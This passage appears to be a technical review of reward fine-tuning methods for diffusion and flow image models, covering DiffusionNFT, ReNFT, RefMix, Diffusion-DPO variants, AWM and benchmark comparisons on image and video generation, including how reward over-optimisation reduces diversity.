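The text-rendering model shows a failure that correcting the velocity cannot fully repair. One prompt describes a smartwatch on a wrist, against a city at dusk, with the words "Step Goal Achieved" on the screen. The model trained with standard DiffusionNFT rendered the words but left out most of the scene. The reward depends only on the rendered text, so omitting the wrist and the city does not lower it. GuidanceNFT restored a recognisable scene in the examples Liu and colleagues selected, but the GenEval score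 shows that prompt-following was not fully restored.

This is *reward over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising because the model exploits what the score leaves out. *ReNFT* (Bao, Wen et al., 2026) describes a subtler case in SD3.5-Medium models trained with DiffusionNFT. After training on GenEval, the models produced plain white backgrounds for prompts that asked for a number of objects, which made the objects easier for the checker to separate and count. Training on PickScore led to warm colours, crowded detail and a bias towards single female subjects. These patterns appeared even with an empty prompt. Empty-prompt samples showed many unrelated subjects and styles before training, but afterwards most were portraits of women with similar framing.

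Training on several rewards at once, as Zheng and colleagues did, covers more qualities. But rewards that score one image at a time cannot detect when all the images for a prompt look alike.

### Measuring and restoring diversity

Bao and colleagues measured diversity on 100 fixed prompts, using the same 12 starting noises for each. For each prompt, they averaged the distances between all 66 pairs of images. They used three learned distances, including DreamSim, which is designed to match human judgements of similarity. DreamSim diversity fell from 0.242 to 0.119 after training on PickScore, and from 0.339 to 0.149 after training on GenEval. The starting model used guidance, which usually makes outputs less varied, so a comparison without guidance might show a larger loss.

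Repeated reweighting narrows the distribution even when each step is exact, and finite groups narrow it further. *RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rare kind of image is often missing from a group. With 24 images per prompt, a kind with probability 0.01 appears in only 21% of groups. When it is missing, nothing in the update directly supports it, so it tends to become rarer still.

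ReNFT repairs a model that has already narrowed. It starts from the trained model and runs 50 further steps, each as follows:

1. Generate 24 images with an empty prompt to reveal the model's habits, and choose the training prompts that resemble these images least.
2. For each chosen prompt, generate two images from the same starting noise. The first uses the original model at every third sampling step, which introduces older alternatives. The second uses the trained model with an empty prompt at every third step, which exaggerates its habits.
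3. Score both images with the original reward. Treat the better one as the positive sample and the worse one as the negative. With continuous rewards, reverse the closest results if fewer than half of the positives come from the first kind of image.
4. Update the model with the DiffusionNFT loss on these pairs.

| | Reward | DreamSim diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PickScore, before training | 21.73 | 0.242 |
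| PickScore, DiffusionNFT | 23.51 | 0.119 |
| PickScore, ReNFT | 23.26 | 0.189 |
| GenEval, before training | 0.654 | 0.339 |
| GenEval, DiffusionNFT | 0.946 | 0.149 |
| GenEval, ReNFT | 0.937 | 0.231 |

Bao and colleagues report that the repaired models keep about 99% of the reward. That figure understates the loss on PickScore, because the untrained model already scores 21.73. The repair removed 14% of the PickScore gain from training and recovered 57% of the lost diversity. For GenEval, the figures were 3% and 43%. Two FLUX.2 models gave similar results without retuning, although the larger one lost nearly a quarter of its PickScore gain.

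The repair is also temporary if training continues. On PickScore, diversity peaked around step 35 and then fell, because images that exaggerated the model's habits started to win more of the comparisons. When prompts were chosen at random instead of by dissimilarity, diversity recovered only briefly and ended below its starting point.

Bao and colleagues conclude that training suppresses alternatives without deleting them. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the original model takes a third of the steps in one of the two images. The original weights certainly still contain the lost variety, but it is less clear whether the trained model could recover it alone.

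### Preventing the loss during training

RefMix is designed to keep varied images in each training group from the start. For three quarters of the images in each group, the original model runs roughly the first tenth of the sampling steps, which largely decide the layout, and the current model finishes the image. Storing a set of the original model's images works less well because, as the current model improves, the stored images score below the group average, and training then pushes the model away from the variety they were meant to provide.

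Kim and colleagues found that RefMix changed PickScore by only about 0.3% when they added it to DiffusionNFT and two related methods. Sampling with the same mixture of models also makes an ordinary DiffusionNFT model's images more varied, but lowers their reward. At equal reward, RefMix produced up to 44% more diversity than this simpler alternative. However, its images no longer come entirely from the old policy, which introduces the kind of velocity gap described above. Letting the current model finish every image helps keep the gap small.

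A more common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from the original velocity. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, object that this penalty controls the sampling path and affects the variety of finished images only indirectly. They keep the penalty but add a reward based on the whole group of images, for example one that favours images unlike the others. With RAM, a related regression method, the combination gave up to 29% more diversity than the penalty alone at equal reward. The developer has to choose how heavily to weight the extra reward, whereas RefMix leaves the reward unchanged.

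### Checks during a training run

Four measurements distinguish these failures:

- Gradient norm, recorded before clipping. A sharp rise is a reason to stop and return to an earlier checkpoint, then strengthen the restoring pull. It is a late warning, and it gives no sign of over-optimisation.
- Held-out rewards, which score qualities that training does not reward. For a text-rendering model, these should include object accuracy and general image quality. The developer should test with and without guidance, since the two can differ greatly, and look at the images themselves, because learned scores share some of the same biases.
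- Diversity at fixed prompts and starting noises, compared with the original model. It needs reading alongside the reward, because broken images can also be far apart. In one ReNFT ablation, diversity rose while the reward collapsed.
- Distance from a separately fitted velocity. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs in 100 updates on 384 images and kept 96 more for testing. On the test images, the old network's flow-matching loss minus the fitted network's estimates how much further the old velocity is from m, because the unpredictable part of the loss cancels. A clearly positive difference reveals a gap. A difference near zero is less informative, since the fitted network may itself be inaccurate.

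## How the diffusion loss compares with other reward-training methods

DiffusionNFT needs fresh images from the model and a score for each one. A developer who has only stored human choices between pairs of images needs a different loss. If the scoring model is a neural network, the developer can also train with its gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the score. Even with fresh images and plain scores, a developer can use a simpler loss than DiffusionNFT's, such as the ordinary diffusion loss with signed weights.

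### Learning from stored pairs: Diffusion-DPO

Image models have no quick way to compute the likelihood ratios in the DPO loss, −log σ(τ · log R⁺ − τ · log R⁻). Wallace and colleagues dealt with this in Diffusion-DPO (2024) by approximating them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, and Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, both retrace the derivation, which has four steps:

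1. Replace the probability of the finished image with the probability of the whole sequence of noisy inputs that led to it. The log-ratio is then a sum with one term for each of the N denoising steps.
2. Pick one denoising step at random and multiply its term by N, instead of adding up all the terms. By Jensen's inequality, the average of this one-step loss is an upper bound on the loss for the whole sequence.
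3. Create the noisy input by adding fresh noise to the stored image, because nobody recorded the sequence that produced it.
4. Treat each denoising step as a normal distribution with a fixed variance. Its log-probability is a squared distance, so the log-ratio becomes a difference between two prediction errors.

For a flow model, define the *excess error* of an image as

D = ‖u − v‖² − ‖u − v_ref‖²,

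where u is the sample's velocity, v is the trained model's prediction and v_ref is the reference model's. D is negative if training has improved the prediction. The Diffusion-DPO loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(−κ · (D⁺ − D⁻)),

where κ is τ times N times a weight for the noise level, which developers usually hold constant. To get step probabilities for flow models, Li, Xu and colleagues derive the loss from a noisy sampler like the one in Flow-GRPO.

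The gradient is the ordinary regression loss's gradient on the preferred image minus its gradient on the rejected one, with both terms multiplied by κ · σ(κ · (D⁺ − D⁻)). As in DPO for language models, the loss depends only on the difference between the two samples, here the difference between their excess errors. If the excess error rises from 0 to 0.001 for the preferred image and from 0 to 0.003 for the rejected one, the loss falls even though the model predicts both images worse than before.

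### Linear-DPO

Li, Xu and colleagues argue that the sigmoid weight suits language models better than image models. A typical κ for image models is about 2,500, far higher than for language models. The weight then starts at 1,250 and drops to a fifth of that once D⁺ − D⁻ reaches −0.0009. Developers compensate with very small learning rates, around 10⁻⁸, and gradient clipping. Because κ sets both the size of the updates and how quickly they fade, the two are hard to tune separately. Li, Xu and colleagues also think the updates fade before the model has refined the details of its images.

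Linear-DPO changes three things. It removes the κ that multiplies the sigmoid, it replaces the sigmoid with a straight line, and it lets the reference model slowly follow the trained one. The new weight is

0.5 + 0.2 · κ · (D⁺ − D⁻), clipped to between 0.01 and 1.

The straight line probably matters less than the name suggests. When κ · (D⁺ − D⁻) is −1, the sigmoid gives 0.27 and the line gives 0.30. At −3 they give 0.05 and 0.01, so the line falls faster, and its minimum of 0.01 exceeds the sigmoid only below about −4.6. The moving reference more likely sustains the updates, because the excess errors return towards zero as the reference catches up. In the ablation, a reference that kept 99.5% of its parameters at each update worked best, while those that kept 99% or 90% did worse than a frozen reference.

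The table shows scores from HPSv3, a learned measure of human preference, for two models trained on Pick-a-Pic v2, a set of 851,293 image pairs:

| Training | SD1.5 | SDXL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.71 | 6.66 |
| Imitating the preferred images | 4.73 | 6.01 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 4.38 | 7.16 |
| Linear-DPO | 5.25 | 7.16 |

On SD1.5, the older and weaker model, imitating the preferred images worked better than Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, imitation made the model worse, probably because weaker models had produced many of the preferred images. Comparing preferred images with rejected ones still helped, since the better image shows what people prefer even if a weak model made it. Linear-DPO clearly beat Diffusion-DPO on SD1.5. On SDXL it had no advantage by this measure, though it kept a small lead on two others.

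Jiang and colleagues are more concerned about overfitting. In a toy problem with eight clusters of points, half of them labelled good, a model trained with Diffusion-DPO missed the ideal distribution and collapsed when training went on too long. One of their remedies is to train one network on the preferred images and another on the rejected ones, both with the ordinary diffusion loss, and to combine them only when sampling:

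v = v_ref + w · (v_pos − v_neg).

If the images came from the old policy, the difference v₊ − v₋ would equal Δ/(α(1 − α)), so it would point in DiffusionNFT's improvement direction. Jiang and colleagues report higher rewards and more varied images than Diffusion-DPO produces. The user can adjust the strength w after training, but every sampling step needs predictions from three networks.

### Signed weights on the diffusion loss

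With fresh, scored images, the most direct method is *advantage weighted matching* (AWM), which Xue and colleagues proposed in 2025. It multiplies the ordinary diffusion loss for each image by the image's advantage A:

L = A · ‖v − u‖².

With suitable weights for the noise levels, the diffusion loss gives a lower bound on log π, which AWM uses in place of log π in the policy gradient. This substitution is less well justified for rejected images, because lowering the bound does not guarantee that the probability itself falls. AWM adds a penalty on ‖v − v_old‖² for stability.

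Lin and colleagues write the gradients of AWM and DiffusionNFT in a common form. If a = 2r − 1 stands for the advantage in both methods, then, up to a constant factor and without AWM's penalty, the two losses push the predicted velocity by

AWM: a · (u − v)

DiffusionNFT: a · (u − v_old) − β · (v − v_old).

The pushes are identical at the first step, when v equals v_old. After that, AWM measures the distance to the sample from the current prediction, while DiffusionNFT measures it from the old one and adds a pull back towards it. The table shows the pushes for a sample with u = 3 and v_old = −0.1:

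| Sample | Current prediction v | AWM | DiffusionNFT, β = 1 | DiffusionNFT, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good (a = 1) | −0.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Good (a = 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Bad (a = −1) | −0.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| Bad (a = −1) | −3.2 | −6.2 | 0 | −2.8 |

AWM and DiffusionNFT treat good samples identically at β = 1. For bad samples, AWM's push grows without bound as the prediction moves away, as in signed regression, so AWM depends on its penalty to limit it. DiffusionNFT's push always weakens with distance, though only slowly at β = 0.1. AWM also does not clip the advantage, so one unusually bad image can have a very large effect.

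The DiffusionNFT loss pulls the prediction towards the old velocity with strength β − a. Lee and colleagues call this pull an "anchor", which is misleading for good images when β is small. At β = 0.1, the strength is negative for any image with a above 0.1, so this part of the loss pushes the prediction away from the old velocity. It acts as an anchor only on average, because a averages about zero within a group.

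### Which differences are real

Much of the variety among reward-training methods comes from how researchers derive them. Lee and colleagues show that more than a dozen methods train the network towards the same kind of target, which is the reference model's prediction plus an estimate of the direction that increases the expected reward. Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and the older DDPO use the same estimate, so they differ only in their weights and in how they limit each update.

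The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the direction that increases the reward. Score-based methods such as Flow-GRPO estimate it from the random noise in each sampling step, which is correct on average but imprecise, especially at low noise levels. Other methods differentiate the reward model, which gives a more precise estimate. However, many of them apply the reward model to a one-step guess at the finished image, which is blurred at high noise levels and so biases the estimate.

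This explains much of the time weighting in published methods. Methods that differentiate the reward tend to give less weight to high noise levels, and improved versions of the score-based methods give less weight to low ones. Lee and colleagues argue that it is better to improve the estimate than to reduce its weight. They drew extra samples at the noise levels that mattered most for the reward, and reached 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated fifth of the training compute of an earlier method, TempFlow-GRPO. They took that method's GenEval results from a published graph rather than rerunning it.

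Lee and colleagues suggest that DiffusionNFT may need a slowly updated old policy because the method fits their formula only approximately. The velocity gap that Wan and colleagues identified is a more specific explanation.

Li, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-Based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, study the family that does include DiffusionNFT. These methods all regress towards

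v_old + A · (u − v_old),

and differ mainly in how they turn scores into A. With the KL penalty of strength T described earlier, the image weights are exponential, which gives a method called FlowAWR. Li, Zhao and Zhao show that a chi-squared penalty gives linear weights instead, as in DiffusionNFT:

1 + (s − mean)/T.

A is the weight minus 1. The linear formula is exact only if no weight is negative, since a negative weight would mean a negative probability. Otherwise the exact solution sets the lowest weights to zero and lowers the others so that they still average 1. For scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 at T = 1:

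| Score | Exponential weight | Linear weight | Exact chi-squared weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.01 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 3.46 | 4 | 3 |

The exact solution limits how strongly training pushes the model away from a bad image, because A never falls below −1. In DiffusionNFT the weight is 1 + (2r − 1)/β, which stays between 0 and 2 at β = 1 but is negative at β = 0.1 for every image with r below 0.45.

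Li, Zhao and Zhao tested the weights on SD3.5-Medium with GenEval as the reward. With T equal to one standard deviation of the scores, the linear formula's condition failed to hold on 86.8% of steps, and training later collapsed. Using the exact weights prevented the collapse. So did keeping the linear weights but replacing the subtracted constant of 1 with one chosen to minimise the noise in the target. With that constant, all three kinds of weight trained stably. The best combination, which they call DiffusionRFT, scored 0.983, hardly above the 0.98 that Zheng and colleagues reported for DiffusionNFT. The choice of weights seems to matter more for stability at large step sizes than for the final score.

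The methods also share an approximation. In theory, each image's weight should be divided by the average weight of all images that could have produced the same noisy input. Nobody can estimate this average reliably, so the methods use the group average instead. Li, Zhao and Zhao prove that the substitution changes the length of the intended step but not its direction. With 0/1 rewards and linear weights r/r̄, the step covers α/r̄ of the distance from v_old to v₊, so it is longer at inputs more likely to lead to success.

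### When scaling matters

Some seemingly trivial differences had large effects in the same experiments. Measuring the error in the predicted clean image instead of the velocity only changes the weight of each noise level. The ratio of the velocity loss to the clean-image loss is 100 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 1. Switching to clean-image error, which DiffusionNFT's adaptive weighting already uses, raised the final training reward by 0.34.

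The choice of noise levels had a smaller effect. Li, Zhao and Zhao compared the levels that the sampler uses with levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The sampler's levels never fell below 0.43, so uniform sampling spent 43% of the training on inputs that do not occur when the model generates images. With one noisy copy of each image, the GenEval score was 0.972 for the sampler's levels and 0.964 for uniform ones. With eight copies, the scores were 0.975 and 0.953, and the uniform run's score then fell by another 0.086 before the run ended.

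Replacing v_old at the start of the target formula with the original model is a more substantial change. The related method RAM does this, so its target stays tied to the original model throughout training. Three runs with this change stalled at a reward below 0.25. Two versions of RAM, with advantages 100 times larger, got past that level and peaked at 0.977 and 0.961, but then fell to zero. An old policy that follows the trained model avoids this choice between updates that are too weak and too strong.

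### Adapting the loss to few-step generators

Sampling takes up much of the compute in reward training, so generators that need only one to four sampling steps could make training faster. But these generators predict the average velocity between noise level t and a lower level t′, while the DiffusionNFT loss requires the instantaneous velocity.

MeanFlowNFT recovers the instantaneous velocity from the average one:

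instantaneous velocity = average velocity + (t − t′) · (rate of change of the average as t increases along the path).

Suppose the velocity along a path is 2t. Its average between 0 and t is t, so at t = 1 the average is 1 and the average's rate of change is also 1. The formula gives 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, which matches the instantaneous velocity at t = 1.

The program computes this correction with the old policy and adds it to both the old and the trained predictions. The correction cancels in their difference, so v_pos and v_neg stay the same distance apart but their centre shifts. DMDNFT, the few-step version with an auxiliary network, learns its centre instead, as GuidanceNFT does.

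Lin and colleagues tested the computed correction on a version of SD3.5-Medium that generates images in four steps. The reward, which was the sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore, started at 1.450. After 400 rounds, it had fallen to 1.440 with the uncorrected DiffusionNFT loss and risen to 1.509 with MeanFlowNFT. MeanFlowNFT also scored higher on HPSv3 (13.23 to 11.79), which was not part of the reward. Its lead on GenEval2 (0.411 to 0.399) was too small to be reliable.

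### Seven methods in one codebase

Lin and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of these losses. They adapted several methods to the four-step model and trained them with the same code for sampling, scoring and testing. Each round used 48 prompts with 24 images per prompt, on eight GPUs, without guidance. Five of the methods use only the scores. These are a version of Flow-GRPO and two versions each of AWM and DiffusionNFT, one of which computes the correction described above while the other fits an auxiliary network.

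ReFL and DiffusionOPSD both differentiate the reward. ReFL takes the old policy's prediction of the clean image, changes it slightly in the direction that raises the reward, and trains the model towards the result. DiffusionOPSD constructs both a better and a worse image in this way, then applies the DiffusionNFT loss to them.

In the first test, the reward was the accuracy of text in the image. A text reader provides no usable gradient, so only the five score-based methods would work. The last column gives the HPSv3 score at the first saved checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 0.82.

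| Method | Accuracy, round 100 | Accuracy, round 200 | HPSv3 (round) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.498 | 0.498 | 12.86 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.645 | 0.776 | not reached |
| AWM, computed correction | 0.661 | 0.802 | not reached |
| AWM, auxiliary network | 0.820 | 0.936 | 5.05 (200) |
| DiffusionNFT, computed correction | 0.850 | 0.934 | 10.64 (100) |
| DiffusionNFT, auxiliary network | 0.829 | 0.897 | 7.58 (100) |

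MeanFlowNFT, which is DiffusionNFT with the computed correction, learned fastest and kept the most image quality. AWM with an auxiliary network caught up by round 200, but its image quality had fallen sharply by then. Lin and colleagues point out that this version of AWM does not pull the model towards the old velocity. The quality figures are not fully comparable because they come from different rounds and the AWM checkpoint has higher text accuracy.

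The second test used the sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore, all of which have gradients. These are the results after 400 rounds:

| Method | Seconds per round | Training reward | HPSv3 | ImageReward | GenEval2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 1.450 | 10.30 | 1.11 | 0.363 |
| Flow-GRPO | 423 | 1.461 | 11.58 | 1.19 | 0.379 |
| AWM, computed correction | 425 | 1.477 | 12.59 | 1.27 | 0.363 |
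| AWM, auxiliary network | 304 | 1.498 | 13.10 | 1.27 | 0.353 |
| DiffusionNFT, computed correction | 435 | 1.509 | 13.23 | 1.39 | 0.407 |
| DiffusionNFT, auxiliary network | 326 | 1.519 | 13.49 | 1.34 | 0.412 |
| DiffusionOPSD | 268 | 1.641 | 13.06 | 1.48 | 0.463 |
| ReFL | 219 | 1.623 | 13.24 | 1.47 | 0.452 |

The two methods that differentiate the reward gained at least 2.5 times as much training reward as the best score-based method, and their rounds took less time. They were also the only methods to raise all three parts of the reward. CLIPScore fell slightly under the five score-based methods, probably because it varied too little within each group to affect which images counted as good.

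Their lead is smaller on the held-out measures. They came first on ImageReward and GenEval2 but not on HPSv3. Their HPSv3 score peaked by round 100 and then declined while the training reward kept rising, so access to the gradient does not prevent over-optimisation.

DiffusionOPSD trains on both a better and a worse image, and ReFL trains only on the better one, yet their results are nearly the same. The worse image may add little when the gradient already gives a direction for improving the better one. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the value of negative samples.

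Each result comes from a single run, and all the methods used the same learning rate, which may not suit them equally well. DiffusionNFT also ranked above Flow-GRPO in the earlier results on the ordinary SD3.5-Medium model. Its lead over AWM is less certain, because one version of AWM did about as well on text accuracy.

When Lin and colleagues sampled the trained models with 8, 16 and 32 steps instead of 4, average scores either fell or barely changed. Some images looked cleaner with 8 or 16 steps. But for two text-heavy prompts, one for each version of DiffusionNFT, the image at 32 steps contained little except the text.

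### The same comparison on video

Differentiating the reward no longer gave an advantage when Lin and colleagues moved to video. They trained a four-step version of Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters, for 250 rounds. The reward combined two forms of HPSv3 with scores for motion quality and text alignment. Only the HPSv3 parts had a usable gradient, and because memory was limited, they computed it from 21 of the 81 frames.

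DiffusionNFT with an auxiliary network raised the training reward from 16.54 to 17.93, and no other method exceeded 16.80. ReFL and DiffusionOPSD ended slightly below the starting value, at 16.46 and 16.26, and Flow-GRPO fell to 15.89. ReFL and DiffusionOPSD also used the most GPU time, about 2,400 and 2,600 GPU-hours, compared with 1,600 to 1,800 for the score-based methods.

The gain did not carry over to VBench, a set of video-quality tests that none of the methods trained on. The starting model scored 83.68 overall, and the seven trained models scored between 83.38 and 83.70. DiffusionNFT with an auxiliary network had the highest training reward but the lowest VBench score, and its videos had the least movement of any method.
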